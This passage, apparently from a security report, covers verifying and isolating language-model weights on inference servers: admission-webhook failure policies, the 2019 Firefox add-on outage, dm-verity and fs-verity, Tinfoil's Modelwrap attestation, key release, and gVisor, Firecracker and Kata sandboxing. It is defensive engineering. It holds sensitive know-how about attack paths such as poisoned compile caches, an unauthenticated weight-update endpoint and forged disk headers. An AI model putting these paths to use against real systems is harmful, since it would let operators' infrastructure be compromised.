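For the validator, Kubernetes' advice is safe only if the administrator adds the second check as well as setting Ignore. That check would have to reject any labelled pod that lacks the verification container. A webhook outage would then still stop the load, unless an engineer had written the container into the pod's definition by hand. With Ignore alone, an outage would let the model load unchecked, without any error. Monitoring is a weaker substitute for the second check, because code in a model file may run before anyone reads the alert. Someone also has to recreate the pods that started during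 the outage, or they will go on running unchecked models.

The last gap is that the init container verifies the files only once and then exits, so anyone who can write to the volume can change them afterward. In Sigstore's example, the inference server's pod mounts the volume without the read-only setting, so even the server could alter its model. Read-only mounts and checks on every read can narrow this gap.

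### What refusing costs

Suppose a company starts 1,000 inference servers a day, and each start needs an online verification service that is available 99.9% of the time. If the starts are spread evenly, about one a day would be refused on average (1,000 × 0.001). If each start needed three such services and they failed independently, about three a day would be refused.

The average doesn't show whether the refusals are spread out or come all at once. An availability of 99.9% allows 86 seconds of downtime a day, and if the downtime came in such short pieces, a retry two minutes later would nearly always work. The same figure also allows a single outage of almost nine hours once a year, which would block about 365 starts in a row. Servers already running would continue, because the check happens only when a server starts, but the company couldn't add servers to handle more traffic or replace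 any that crashed.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, when machines or whole zones fail, the resulting burst of changes to pods can also overload a webhook and make it time out. A webhook can even block its own recovery if it intercepts the pods it needs in order to restart.

Frequent false refusals put pressure on staff to bypass the check. If someone tampered with a model once in ten years and the check wrongly refused one start a day, engineers would see about 3,650 false refusals for every correct one, and they would probably learn to override the check without looking. Clear error messages can help. An engineer should be able to tell "could not reach the log" from "the hash of shard 3 is wrong" at a glance, because the two problems require very different responses.

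Mozilla had a much larger failure of this kind with its Firefox browser. Firefox accepts add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if Mozilla has signed them. Mozilla introduced this rule in 2015 because of serious problems with malicious add-ons. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, which connected their signatures to Mozilla's root certificate. When the intermediate certificate expired on 4 May 2019, Firefox began to disable add-ons that nobody had tampered with. According to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, about 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons.

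Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the repair. Each copy of Firefox rechecked its add-ons about once a day, so many users hadn't lost theirs yet. Mozilla first sent out a change that stopped these rechecks, deliberately failing open for add-ons already installed. Re-signing every add-on would have taken too long, so Mozilla made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, which made the existing signatures valid again.

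Making that certificate took time because Mozilla kept its root key offline, and an engineer had to drive to it. The first attempts produced the wrong certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began shipping the fix less than nine hours after it learned of the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons. Rescorla (2019), in *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result*, acknowledges that Mozilla tested its fixes less thoroughly than it would have liked.

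The teams that ran Mozilla's signing systems knew that the intermediate certificate was about to expire, and Mozilla had already generated a replacement and planned to deploy it, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019). But those teams believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. The teams responsible for the check in Firefox knew that it ignored the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but may not have realised that it still enforced the date on the intermediate certificate. The testers didn't know that this case needed a test.

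An operator that verifies models against a publisher's certificate could have the same problem. If Alder's certificate expired and the verifier enforced the date, every server that tried to load Alder's model would refuse it, even though the operator had approved those same files. Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether a signature should stay acceptable if it was valid when it was made. Sigstore's own signing method, which uses short-lived certificates, already accepts such signatures.

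The Mozilla case is good evidence that a fail-closed system can do a lot of harm without an attacker. It is weaker evidence against failing closed in general, because Firefox refused the add-ons over an expired certificate, and a wrong hash is a much better reason to refuse a file.

Massacci makes a more basic objection, that a refusal can be dangerous when software controls physical objects. Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with access to information, where a refusal leaves the user no worse off than before. In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The heating controllers kept rebooting to restore it, and the heating eventually shut down in freezing weather. Massacci also cites the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which the pilots couldn't override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor data.

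When a failed check stops a chatbot or coding assistant from starting, the result is usually slower service or an outage. A model that helps control a vehicle or monitor patients is closer to Massacci's examples. Even there, loading an altered model could be more dangerous than loading none, and Massacci's examples concern people who couldn't take control, not unverified software. Massacci's objection is a good reason to plan a safe fallback for these systems, such as manual control or an older model.

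### Staying available without loading unverified models

Offline verification works without contacting the log. The bundle already holds the details of the log entry, so the server can check them using stored copies of Sigstore's public keys. Red Hat describes its version of the validator as suitable for disconnected environments. The operator still has to update the stored keys from time to time, or the verifier will lack the new key when Sigstore replaces one.

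A server that compares files only with a pinned root hash has no certificate to check, so an expired certificate like Mozilla's couldn't stop it. But the server also won't detect that Alder has withdrawn a release or reported a stolen account, so someone at the company has to follow such news and remove the pin.

**A last known good version** keeps the service going when a new release fails its check. The company stores the previous release with its own pinned hash, and the server verifies and loads that one instead. For Kimi K3, this would take another 1.56 terabytes of storage. An attacker could also use the fallback to force a rollback. Damaging version 2 of Alder's model, for example, would make the servers return to version 1, which has a faulty chat template. The company should therefore keep only versions it would still accept in production and investigate every fallback as an incident.

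Enforcing the check in stages exposes faults before they can stop the whole service. Kubernetes recommends installing a new webhook in a test namespace with the policy set to Ignore, watching for problems, and then extending it to other namespaces. An administrator would then have to change the validator's policy to Fail or add the second check, because a temporary Ignore could easily become permanent.

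Kubernetes counts the requests that webhooks reject and records whether the webhook denied the request or failed to respond. Under the Fail policy, that count would show an outage of the validator's webhook, but it would miss models with bad signatures because the webhook succeeds when it adds the init container, and verification fails later, inside the pod. An administrator needs a separate alert for init containers that exit with an error.

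Saint-Andre and Miller suggest testing certificates by setting the clocks on some test machines to a future date. An operator could load its signed models on a machine whose clock is a year ahead and see which ones the verifier rejects.

**Emergency overrides** let a load proceed when the check itself is broken. Kubernetes' documentation includes an example called "breakglass", in which requests from specially authorised users skip a webhook. Kubernetes can also record each call to a webhook that modifies requests, and whether the webhook changed anything. An administrator could use these records to find the pods that started without verification and recreate them later.

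An override that approves one exact release for a limited time is safer than one that turns the check off for everyone. If the log is down but the hashes match a release the company has already approved, an engineer has good grounds to load the model. A wrong hash should have no override, because the right response is to fetch another copy. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege would favour requiring two people to approve an override, so that one stolen account or one tired engineer couldn't approve a bad model.

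### What official and industry guidance asks for

Guidance generally supports verification but gives less help with what to do when a check fails. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model's integrity before any use, including when it reaches a hub and when someone selects it for deployment. RAND, a research organisation, lists security controls for model weights that include regular verification with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. The list also includes regular backups in secure locations, which would supply a last known good version. None of the listed controls requires a server to stop loading after a failed check, and "regularly" could mean once a week rather than at every start.

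The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a more detailed project from OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security standards. It lists testable requirements for a system from data collection to retirement. Its early outline included categories for changes to models, secure deployment and the supply chain, all of which bear on loading. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a commentary for security executives, reports the release of version 1.0. The emphasis on testing suits this subject because an auditor can give a server a damaged model and see whether it starts.

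New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies discuss hashes and signatures as a way to check a model against its source. Massacci quotes an older document that addresses failure more directly, a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security catalogue on industrial control systems. The catalogue requires an organisation to select an appropriate failure mode, such as open or closed, but gives no method for choosing one.

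In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, the model's user decides which signers to trust and which policies to enforce, and can withdraw trust from a signer that makes a false claim. The coalition argues that this makes it easier to react when someone compromises a supplier. The scheme also means that a publisher's signature has no effect on a server whose operator never wrote a rule for failed checks.

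## Read-only mounts and checking every read

The validator checks the files once. After that, a read-only mount stops the inference server from changing them, but someone with another way to reach them could still do so. The mount also doesn't show that the files were correct to begin with, since a server can also mount a tampered model read-only. To catch changes made outside the mount, the machine has to check the data as the server reads it.

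### What a read-only mount prevents

Suppose ten servers load Alder's model from one shared volume, and each has a writable mount. An attacker gets to run code on one server by sending it a request that exploits a bug in its software, then edits the chat template on the volume. Each of the ten servers loads the edited template the next time it restarts. The init container would catch the edit only when Kubernetes creates a new pod. It would then refuse the model, so the attacker would still have prevented any new server from starting.

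Read-only mounts would block the attempt to edit the template, unless the container had enough privileges to change its own mounts. KServe uses read-only mounts by default, but an engineer can turn this off with one line of configuration.

The attacker could still alter the copy of the model in the compromised server's memory. vLLM's *Security* lists an endpoint, `/update_weights`, that changes a running model's weights without requiring the server's API key. A change in memory doesn't reach the other servers and disappears at the next restart, but an operator should still block outside access to this endpoint. vLLM recommends a reverse proxy that forwards only approved requests.

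A read-only mount may also protect only one path to the files. On Linux, an administrator can attach an existing folder at a second path and make only that path read-only. Debian's *MOUNT(8)* warns that the original path stays writable, so any program that can write to it can still change the files.

A read-only mount may also leave file systems mounted inside it writable. If /models is read-only but another file system is attached at /models/adapters, the server may still be able to write to the adapters. Kubernetes (2024) introduced the `recursiveReadOnly` setting to close this gap, but left it off by default so that existing configurations would keep working. It has to be set alongside the ordinary `readOnly` option.

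A file system may write to its disk even when mounted read-only. Linux file systems often keep a journal of unfinished changes, and after a crash they may need to complete those changes before anyone can use the files. Chinner (2024) confirms this in *Modification of block device by R/O mount*. These writes are harmless for most purposes, but they can change the hash of the whole disk.

Kubernetes can also mount a model packaged like a container image. According to Kubernetes (2024), these image volumes are read-only and programs can't run directly from them. Python can still read a script from such a volume and run it, because the Python interpreter is stored elsewhere, so operators still have to keep `trust_remote_code` off for models whose code nobody has reviewed.

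### What stays writable

An inference server needs to write some files, such as compiled code, temporary data and logs. The compiled code is the most dangerous. vLLM caches it to avoid compiling it at every start, and loads it without checking its integrity. Some of the cache formats can run arbitrary code when loaded. An attacker who can write to the cache can therefore take over the server at its next start without changing any signed files.

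Sharing a cache between servers spreads this risk. AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, can copy compiled models to a remote store so that other machines can skip compilation, which can take several minutes for a large model. But if every server can write to the store, one compromised server can plant code for all the others. It is safer to let a trusted build system fill the store and give the servers read-only access.

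| What the server writes | Risk if an attacker can change it | How to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled code, by default under `~/.cache/vllm` | Runs the attacker's code at the next start | Give each server a private cache, or copy one from a trusted build |
| Triton's GPU code, under `~/.triton/cache` if vLLM's compile cache is off | The same | Restrict this folder too |
| Downloaded assets, such as tokenizer files | Makes the server misread prompts | Load these files from the verified model folder |
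| Temporary files | Fills the disk, or stores the attacker's tools | Keep them in memory, with a size limit, and delete them at shutdown |
| Logs | Hides evidence of the attack | Send them to another machine, where the server can't edit them |

### The check-to-use gap

The simplest way to close the check-to-use gap is to read each file into memory once, then hash and load those same bytes. This works well for config.json and the chat template. A 17-gigabyte shard requires at least that much spare memory, and the loader has to accept data from memory instead of reopening the file.

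The private copy in the earlier pseudocode works similarly. It is safe as long as nobody else can write to the disk that holds it. But on a rented machine, the company that runs the host may control that disk too.

If the data might change later, the remaining option is to check it at every read. An ordinary hash of a whole shard is impractical for this, because the server would have to read and hash all 17 gigabytes again to check one small piece.

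### How dm-verity checks each block

A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes in which a single value at the top, the root hash, commits to all the data. This allows a system to check the data one piece at a time. dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature, uses a Merkle tree to check a read-only volume.

The veritysetup tool divides a volume, such as one with 140 gigabytes of model files, into 4,096-byte blocks and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It then packs the hashes into blocks of the same size, with 128 hashes in each, and hashes those blocks. It repeats this until only one block is left.

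| Level | Number of blocks | Calculation, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 | 140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 | 34,179,688 ÷ 128 |
| Second level | 2,087 | 267,029 ÷ 128 |
| Third level | 17 | 2,087 ÷ 128 |
| Fourth level | 1 | 17 ÷ 128 |

The four levels of hashes contain 269,134 blocks and take up about 1.10 gigabytes, or 0.8% of the model's size. The root hash is the hash of the one block at the top and is 32 bytes long.

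When the server reads part of a shard, the kernel does the following:

1. It reads the data block from the disk and hashes it.
2. It compares the result with the hash stored for that block in the first level of the tree.
3. It hashes the first-level block that contained this hash, and compares the result with the second level.
4. It continues to the top of the tree and compares the last result with the root hash.
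5. If everything matches, the server gets the data. If anything differs, the read fails with an error.

If an attacker changes one byte of a shard, the check fails at step 2. If the attacker also replaces the stored hash, the first-level block that holds it changes too, and the check fails at step 3. Each further change moves the mismatch up a level, until it reaches the root hash, which isn't on the disk.

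The kernel rarely has to check every level of the tree, because it keeps verified hash blocks in memory and stops when it reaches one. If a server reads a model from beginning to end, the kernel usually has to compute only one new hash for 127 out of 128 data blocks. Reading blocks in random order is slower.

These checks depend on where the root hash comes from. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that nothing above the root hash authenticates it, so whoever sets up the volume must get it from a trusted source. The kernel can also require a signature on the root hash, but an operator must still pin the exact value to prevent rollbacks.

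Some of dm-verity's settings weaken it. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but still gives it to the server. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each data block only the first time it reads it from the disk. Even if a server loads a model only once, the kernel may discard some of the data from memory when space runs short and later reread it without checking it again, and an attacker could have changed it by then.

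dm-verity also reports problems later than a signature check would. If the altered block is in the last shard, the server may spend several minutes loading before it gets an error. It never receives the bad data, but the operator finds out late. An operator who would rather know at the start can have veritysetup check the whole volume first, at the cost of reading it twice. dm-verity doesn't protect data once it has left the disk, so it can't detect a bit that flips in memory afterwards.

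### fs-verity for individual files

dm-verity needs a volume that never changes, which is inconvenient for a disk where a company regularly adds and removes models. fs-verity applies the same idea to single files on a writable file system. An administrator turns it on for a file, and the file system builds a Merkle tree and stores it with the file. After that, nobody can write to the file, and any read of altered data fails.

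fs-verity protects a file's contents but not its name. An attacker with access to the folder could delete Alder's third shard and put a different file in its place. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* therefore relies on trusted software to check that each file is the right one. The loader can ask the kernel for the file's fs-verity digest, which takes the same short time for a file of any size, and compare it with a trusted list. It should then read the weights through the same open file, because an attacker could swap the file if the loader closed it and reopened it by name.

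fs-verity calculates a file's digest from its Merkle tree, so the digest won't match the ordinary SHA-256 file hash in an OMS manifest. An operator could verify the signed manifest once, turn on fs-verity, and record the digests to check at later starts. A copy of the file on another disk wouldn't be protected until the operator turned on fs-verity there too.

fs-verity also rules out some fast ways of reading files. Direct reads, which skip the kernel's usual copy in main memory, would bypass the check, so the file system falls back to ordinary reads. An operator probably can't combine fs-verity with the full speed of GPUDirect Storage for that reason.

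composefs extends fs-verity from single files to a whole folder. It stores the names and expected digests in a separate image, and the kernel can compare each file with that image. According to *Sealing with composefs* (2026), the kernel ignores those digests by default, so an administrator has to turn the comparison on.

For a model that doesn't change between releases, dm-verity is simpler. One root hash covers every file, name and folder, so the loader doesn't need a list of digests or any new code.

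### Modelwrap: from a root hash to a running server

Tinfoil runs open-weight models for customers and uses dm-verity to show them which model is handling their requests. Its servers run in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the owner of the physical machine can't read or alter it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software the virtual machine started with.

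An attestation on its own says nothing about the weights, because the server loads them after the machine has started. Tinfoil (2026) solves this by having the attestation cover the root hash and the software that enforces it. Its open-source tool, Modelwrap, prepares the model, and the rest happens when the machine starts:

1. Modelwrap downloads one specific commit of a model from Hugging Face and checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums.
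2. It puts the files in an EROFS image. EROFS is a file system designed only for reading, so it has no journal to replay.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root hash.
4. Tinfoil writes the root hash in a public configuration file, and puts the hash of that file on the kernel command line, the list of settings that the kernel receives when it starts.
5. The processor includes the command line in its attestation.
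6. As the machine starts, it checks that the configuration file matches the hash on the command line. It then mounts the image read-only, with dm-verity checking every read.
7. The customer's software checks the attestation and compares it with the values that Tinfoil has published in Sigstore's log. It sends a prompt only if they match.

If the owner of the physical machine alters a shard, the server gets a read error. If the owner changes the root hash in the configuration file, the file no longer matches the command line. Changing the command line as well would produce a different attestation, and the customer's software would not connect. The kernel does the checking, so vLLM needs no modification.

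The image is reproducible, so the same commit always gives the same bytes. Tinfoil fixes the versions of the build tools and numbers each file layout it has used. Anyone can download the same commit, run Modelwrap and check whether they get the same root hash. For a private model, customers can confirm that it hasn't changed since yesterday, but they can't compare it with the original.

Checking the root hash won't detect tampering that was already in the Hugging Face commit, so an operator should verify the publisher's signature before making the image.

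Tinfoil could also change the model. Customers of its shared service connect to a router, which checks each model server against the latest release of that model's configuration, according to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the router would accept it. The change would appear in the public log, so customers who need the same model every time have to watch for new releases.

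### Why Modelwrap ignores metadata on the disk

A dm-verity volume usually has a header that records settings such as the block size, the number of data blocks and the salt (an extra value included in every hash). veritysetup normally reads these settings from the header. But the header is on the disk, where an attacker can edit it, and the kernel relies on other software to verify it.

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes related flaws in eight confidential computing systems, which people use for private AI inference, among other things. All eight encrypted their disks with LUKS2, a standard Linux format whose header names the encryption method. One method that LUKS2 accepted does not encrypt anything. An attacker with access to the disk could select it in the header, and the virtual machine would then write its secrets to the disk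 unencrypted, without any error. Trail of Bits knew of no attacks, and seven of the eight projects had released fixes by publication.

The recommended fix also closes a check-to-use gap. The virtual machine copies the header into its protected memory, checks that copy, and uses only it from then on. If it checked the header on the disk and then read it again, the host could switch headers between the two reads.

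Since version 0.2.1, released in July 2026, Modelwrap has opened volumes with an option that makes veritysetup skip the header, as Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) documents. The block size and hash function are fixed in the software. Modelwrap calculates the salt from the model's name and commit, and the number of data blocks from a value in the attested configuration.

A false dm-verity header would probably do less harm than a false LUKS2 header, because the data would still have to match the root hash. Most changes would make the reads fail. But any program that reads a header written by an attacker could have a bug the attacker can exploit, and skipping the header removes that risk with little effort.

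### When a single check is enough

Tinfoil argues that signing tools such as Sigstore's are too weak for its purposes, because they verify the files only once and a malicious host can change them afterwards. The argument holds for a company that rents its machines and doesn't want to trust their owner. It also holds for network storage that other people can write to, even if the operator owns the server.

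The argument for checking every read is weaker for an operator that runs its own machines and copies each model to a private local disk before checking it. An attacker would need control of the machine to change the files, and with that control could also turn off dm-verity or alter the weights in memory. Checking every read would still catch disk errors that occur after the first check, but it would add little protection against attackers.

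| Who or what changes the files after the first check | Read-only mount | dm-verity on an ordinary server | dm-verity in an attested confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the inference server | Blocks the change | Blocks the change | Blocks the change |
| Another program that can write to the storage | No protection | The read fails | The read fails |
| A disk error | No protection | The read fails | The read fails |
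| The administrator of the physical machine | No protection | Little protection, since the administrator can turn it off | The read fails, if the processor's protections hold |

dm-verity makes the first load slower but has no effect on speed once the weights are in GPU memory. For an operator with shared storage, it is probably worth using even without confidential virtual machines. It needs no special hardware, and a read error is harder to ignore than a warning in a log.

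### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

dm-verity protects the weights against changes but doesn't keep them secret. A company that lets customers run its private model on their own hardware may want both. With attested key release, the company delivers the weights encrypted and gives out the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner stores the decryption key with a key service, along with a policy that lists the approved software and hardware. When a confidential virtual machine starts, a verifier sends it a new random number. The machine replies with signed evidence about its processor, GPU and software. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over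 a secure channel, and the machine decrypts the weights in protected memory. Kata Containers can start confidential virtual machines that use the same procedure.

This design fails closed. A badly written start-up script can load a model even after its signature check fails, but it can't load encrypted weights without the key.

The strictness also makes updates harder. Any change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server changes the machine's measurements, which are the hashes of its software in the attestation. Someone must record and approve the new measurements before the machine can get its production keys, according to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*. An urgent security fix could take a model offline if nobody has approved the new measurements in advance.

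The policy also has to cover everything that could let an attacker obtain the key. Some systems keep the key on the machine, locked to a virtual security chip that releases it when certain measurements match. Red Hat Developer's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) points out that every copy of a public operating system image can have the same values for some of these measurements. An attacker could start another copy of that image on the same virtual machine, log in with their own password and obtain the key. NVIDIA's design disables interactive logins for the approved image.

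Encryption doesn't replace dm-verity, because the usual method of encrypting a Linux disk doesn't detect changes. An attacker without the key can't choose the new weights but can scramble part of a shard, and the server may load the result without an error. The attacker can also restore an older copy of the encrypted data. Even encryption with built-in integrity checks can miss this, because the attacker can restore the old check values too.

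*Full disk encryption for Confidential Computing guests* (Esposito and Kuznetsov, 2026) recommends dm-verity for the parts of a disk that never change, and encryption with integrity checks for the rest. It acknowledges that an attacker can still roll back the writable part to an earlier version. Model weights belong in the read-only part, where the root hash matches only one version of the data. Modelwrap's encrypted format combines encryption with dm-verity by decrypting each block and then checking it against the root hash.

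Once the machine has decrypted the weights, the inference server and any malicious code running inside it can read them. Key release keeps the weights from the owner of the physical machine, but it doesn't stop a compromised server from sending them over the network.

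## How gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers confine an inference server

Suppose an operator loads a model that already contained malicious code when its publisher signed it. The signature is valid and dm-verity returns every block without an error, so the code runs inside the inference server with the server's permissions. What else the code can reach depends mostly on which software handles the server's requests to the operating system. Two such requests are enough to compare the runtimes: reading part of a weight file and reserving GPU memory to hold it.

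### An ordinary container

In an ordinary container, the host kernel answers both. To read the file, the server makes a system call. The kernel looks up the file in the container's view of the file system, checks the permissions, finds the file's blocks on disk, has the disk driver fetch them and copies the data into the server's memory. All of that code, like the code behind the hundreds of other system calls, has full control of the machine, so one exploitable bug in any of it may be enough for an escape.

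The GPU request also reaches the host kernel. NVIDIA's driver presents the GPU to programs as a few special files, such as /dev/nvidia0. The server uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, which opens these files and sends commands with ioctl, a system call for device-specific commands. The part of the driver that receives these commands is a module of the host kernel, so a bug in that module can be as damaging as a bug in Linux itself.

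After setup, most data doesn't pass through ioctl. According to gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for its GPU support, programs generally exchange data with the GPU through memory that the driver maps for them. A sandbox that inspects ioctl commands can therefore detect a server reserving memory for a shard, but can't read the weights that go into it.

### gVisor: a second kernel in an ordinary process

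gVisor puts another kernel between the server and the host. Its developers call this kernel the Sentry. (It has nothing to do with Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, which hashes models on GPUs.) gVisor's Sentry is in essence a version of the Linux kernel rewritten in the Go programming language, and it runs as a process without special privileges.

When the server tries to read a weight file, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to its Sentry. If the Sentry needs data from the disk, it makes its own request to the host kernel and never forwards the server's call. The host kernel still runs its file system and disk driver code, but an attacker who controls the server no longer chooses exactly what that code receives.

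A second process, the gofer, controls which host files gVisor's Sentry can reach. In the original design, the Sentry couldn't open host files itself and had to request them from the gofer, which had access only to the container's own folders. To save time, newer versions have the gofer open those folders once at startup, and the Sentry then opens the files inside them directly. An attacker who took over the Sentry could then read everything in the container's folders without going through the gofer, but the rest of the host's files would still be out of reach. The gofer does little to protect the weights, since the server has to be able to read them anyway.

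To get from the server to the host, an attacker normally has to exploit a bug in gVisor's Sentry and then another in the host kernel. The Sentry is written in Go, which rules out most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C, but not mistakes in logic. An attacker who breaks the Sentry controls an ordinary process under a seccomp filter, which lists the system calls that the host kernel will accept from that process. The second bug therefore has to be in the part of the kernel that those calls can reach.

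The GPU is the exception. gVisor has no GPU driver of its own, so it uses a component called nvproxy to pass commands to NVIDIA's driver on the host. When the server asks for GPU memory, this happens:

1. The server's CUDA library sends an ioctl command to what looks like an ordinary NVIDIA device file.
2. gVisor's Sentry receives the command and checks whether nvproxy supports it. If not, the command fails.
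3. nvproxy copies the command's parameters, and any data they point to, from the server's memory into gVisor's Sentry.
4. It replaces memory addresses and file references that would make no sense outside the sandbox, then sends the command to the host driver.
5. The host's seccomp filter checks that the command is on the list for this driver version.
6. NVIDIA's driver carries out the command, and nvproxy copies the result back to the server.

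nvproxy translates commands but doesn't reproduce the driver's logic. If the driver has a bug in a command that inference needs, the attacker can send that command through nvproxy and attack the host kernel directly, without breaking gVisor's Sentry first. gVisor's *GPU Support* is frank about this, and tells users to keep NVIDIA's drivers up to date with or without gVisor. The design document explicitly excludes any isolation between GPU workloads beyond what the driver and hardware already give. For example, the driver normally stops one program from using GPU objects that another program created. If that protection failed, gVisor wouldn't by default supply another. gVisor also doesn't check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly.

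By default, nvproxy allows the driver's computing and basic utility functions but blocks graphics and video, which inference doesn't use. This makes a flaw in the driver's graphics code much harder to reach. An operator can allow more functions with a flag, but a language model server rarely needs them. To build the list of supported commands, nvproxy's developers ran many GPU programs and recorded what they sent.

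The seccomp filter is a weaker backstop for NVIDIA ioctl calls than for ordinary system calls. It can check an ioctl's command number, but not the data in memory that the call points to. One NVIDIA command, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, covers a second set of commands, and the data specifies which one to run. gVisor's Sentry can inspect that data, but if an attacker takes over the Sentry, the filter lets through every command in the second set.

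gVisor can also complicate driver updates. NVIDIA may change the format of its commands from one release to the next, so nvproxy accepts only driver versions it knows. It supports the versions available in Google's Kubernetes service and drops them when Google does. As of 2023, NVIDIA was disclosing driver flaws in batches every three to four months. If the fix is in a version that the operator's copy of gVisor doesn't recognise, the operator has to update gVisor too, and may have to wait for a release that supports it. A flag can force nvproxy to treat an unknown driver as a known one, but gVisor rejects bug reports from anyone who has set it.

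gVisor protects the host well against malicious code that attacks Linux, but much less well against code that attacks NVIDIA's driver. This protection is still a large gain, because an inference server includes a lot of third-party software unrelated to the GPU.

### Firecracker: a small virtual machine

A virtual machine protects the host kernel in a different way. The server gets a complete kernel of its own, called the guest kernel, and the processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM sets this up. A further program, the virtual machine monitor or hypervisor, imitates the hardware the guest expects, such as a disk and a network card. (Strictly, KVM is part of the hypervisor too.)

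Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote for short-lived jobs. AWS explains in *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* that existing virtualization wasn't designed for programs that start in response to an event and may finish soon afterwards. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are minimal virtual machines with few emulated devices.

Firecracker has no way to share a host folder with the guest, so the operator has to supply the weights as a virtual disk. When the server reads a shard, the guest kernel's file system works out which disk blocks to fetch, and the guest kernel writes a request into memory that it shares with Firecracker. Firecracker then reads those blocks from a disk image on the host, and the host kernel handles this read like any other program's. An image like the ones Modelwrap makes works well here because it is already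 a read-only disk with its own hash tree. The operator should also make the virtual disk read-only in Firecracker's configuration. An attacker who controls the guest kernel could ignore a read-only mount inside the guest, but couldn't make Firecracker write to a disk that it opened only for reading.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is therefore still confined to the virtual machine. The next target is the Firecracker code that interprets the guest's requests, and each virtual device adds to that code. Firecracker now has more than the five emulated devices listed on the project's website. The release notes for version 1.16.0 (June 2026) mention virtual devices for disks, persistent memory, networking, sockets, random numbers, extra memory and memory reclamation, as well as a serial console. Most of these are optional, so an operator can keep the number down by attaching only a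 disk and, if necessary, a network card.

Firecracker gives the guest only a few virtual devices, but even a small set can have a serious bug. *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes one in the code that connects the devices to the guest. Someone with root privileges in the guest could use it to crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host.

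An attacker who breaks out of the guest into the Firecracker process should be able to do very little there, because a helper program called the jailer has already restricted it. As antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) explains, the jailer starts with root privileges. It confines the future Firecracker process to one folder, gives it a separate view of the system, and limits the resources it can use. It then gives up its privileges and turns into Firecracker, so no privileged helper keeps running. To escape the jail, the attacker would need another bug, this time in the host kernel. A bug in KVM would be worse, because KVM is part of the host kernel and an attacker who exploited it from the guest would bypass both Firecracker and the jail.

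### Firecracker and GPUs

The second request, for GPU memory, fails in a standard Firecracker microVM because it has no GPU. GPU passthrough would require Firecracker to use VFIO, a Linux framework that assigns a physical device to a virtual machine. The guest would then run its own NVIDIA driver and control the GPU directly.

ShadowCurse (2026) proposes adding VFIO support to Firecracker in pull request 5870, which was still open in mid-June 2026. Firecracker 1.16.0 can add and remove virtual disks and network cards while a microVM is running, but its release notes don't list VFIO support. An operator who wants to use GPUs with Firecracker can check the notes of later releases for number 5870 before buying hardware.

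A GPU can read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor, so a guest that controls the GPU could use it to read the host's memory. The IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, protects against this. In the proposal, ShadowCurse makes it mandatory for passthrough. Some devices can also reach each other without going through the IOMMU. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* explains that Linux puts such devices in one group, and the whole group has to go to the same owner. If a GPU shares a group with a network card, for instance, the operator can't give them to different microVMs.

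Even after a merge, the feature would suit few inference servers at first. The proposed tests use NVMe disks rather than GPUs, and Firecracker couldn't take snapshots of a microVM with a passed-through device. Firecracker's earlier plan for this work set a minimum goal of passing through one physical GPU and excluded shared GPUs, GPUDirect Storage and direct communication between devices, among other features. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights don't fit in any single GPU, and the GPUs that share such a model have to exchange data constantly. Without a direct connection, they would have to send that data through main memory, which is much slower.

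Firecracker is more useful for tasks that support a GPU server than for running the server itself. An operator could open an unfamiliar model in a microVM, convert it from the old PyTorch format to safetensors, and then discard the microVM along with any code that ran in it. The conversion removes executable code from the model file but not a backdoor in the weights. Firecracker also suits small models that run on the CPU.

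### Kata Containers: one virtual machine per pod

Kata Containers runs containers inside a virtual machine and works with the usual container tools. An engineer submits a pod to Kubernetes and names Kata as the runtime. Kata then starts a virtual machine with its own kernel. Inside the virtual machine, a small program called the agent receives instructions from Kata on the host and starts the pod's containers.

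All containers in the pod share that one guest kernel. If an engineer puts a logging program with a cloud password in the same pod as the inference server, only an ordinary container boundary separates them. A program with valuable credentials should run in its own pod. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel also controls the agent, so the agent isn't a barrier against malicious code, and the software on the host has to treat its replies as untrusted.

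A file read starts in the guest kernel, as in Firecracker. But Kata can share a host folder through the virtio-fs protocol, so the operator doesn't have to turn the weights into a disk image. The guest kernel sends the request to a file-sharing service on the host, which reads the file with ordinary system calls. An attacker can target that service as well as the hypervisor and KVM. The host should also share the weights read-only, for the same reason as with Firecracker's disks.

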